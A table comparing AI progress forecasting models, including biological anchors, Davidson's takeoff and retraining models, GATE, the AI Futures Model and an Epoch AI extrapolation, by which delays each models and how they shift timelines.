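| Biological anchors | Long feedback during training | Counts the time as extra FLOP | About ten years for month-long feedback, if compute grows half an order of magnitude a year |
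| Davidson's takeoff model | Hardware research to chips; parallel research; deployment | A lag, an exponent and a correction by hand | The hand correction makes the transition about 30% longer |
| *GATE* | Limits on the supply of chips and other capital | Higher costs for fast expansion | No separate estimate |
| AI Futures Model | Parallel research; limited compute for experiments | Exponents and a ceiling on throughput | Adding experiment compute delays the superhuman coder by about one year |
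| *Pseudocode for the model* | Running time of each experiment | A separate duration for each | No forecast |
| Davidson's retraining model | Training each generation | An explicit first training run | A software intelligence explosion takes from 20% longer to three times as long |
| Epoch AI's lead-time extrapolation | Construction and investors' caution | About one extra year per tenfold increase in compute | A trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2035 instead of 2030 |
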